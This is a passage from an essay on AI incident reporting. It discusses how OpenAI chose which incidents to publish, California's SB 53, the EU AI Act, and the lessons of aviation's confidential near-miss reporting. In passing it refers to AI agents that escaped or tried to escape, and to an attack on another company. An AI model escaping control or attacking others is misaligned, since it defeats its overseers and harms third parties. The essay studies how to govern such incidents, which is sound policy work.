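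Outsiders would also need to know how the company chose which incidents to publish. It might publish those that victims had already noticed, which would tend to be the worst, and leave out many minor ones. Or it might leave out the incidents that would embarrass it most. OpenAI may have had good reasons for some of the gap between 80 and 27, since a few incidents could have been trivial, still under investigation, or too easy for attackers to copy. A table of incident counts by month and severity would have let outsiders estimate the rate without revealing how any agent escaped.

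Companies cannot count incidents they fail to detect, so a developer with good monitoring may report more incidents than a careless rival and look more dangerous. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, partly by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Such a rule would make companies' figures easier to compare. It could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors may find it harder to pay for the monitoring, as the executive Darren Kimura points out in the article.

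### Does blame discourage reporting?

A common objection to publishing incidents is that companies will report less if every report brings public anger or a lawsuit. OpenAI's experience gives some support to this objection, because the state's complaint relies partly on incidents the company disclosed itself. Arnold and Llerena also note that while reporting remains voluntary, open companies will face more scrutiny than secretive ones.

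Aviation deals with this problem by handling near misses and accidents separately. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send confidential reports of unsafe situations to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names and puts many of the reports in a public database. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A separate public body investigates accidents and publishes its findings, naming the airline.

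Like NASA's aviation reporting system, California's SB 53 provides confidentiality, but it provides for publishing only combined figures, while NASA publishes accounts that other pilots can learn from. Fuller accounts would be harder to anonymise in AI because so few companies train frontier models that many readers could guess which one an incident involved. The aviation system also mainly protects individual workers. An engineer who reports a mistake deserves that protection more than a company that chose to continue a dangerous test.

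AI rules could still follow the same division. A developer could confidentially report an agent that tried and failed to escape, and officials could publish the lesson without naming the developer. An attack on another company would lead to a public investigation whose scope the developer did not set, though investigators could keep the technical details secret.

Compulsory reporting would also weaken the objection, because a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by staying silent. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Regulators could make this assurance more credible by penalising late or missing reports more heavily than the incidents themselves. A company would then have less to fear from reporting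 promptly, but it would still have to explain why it had carried on after an earlier warning.
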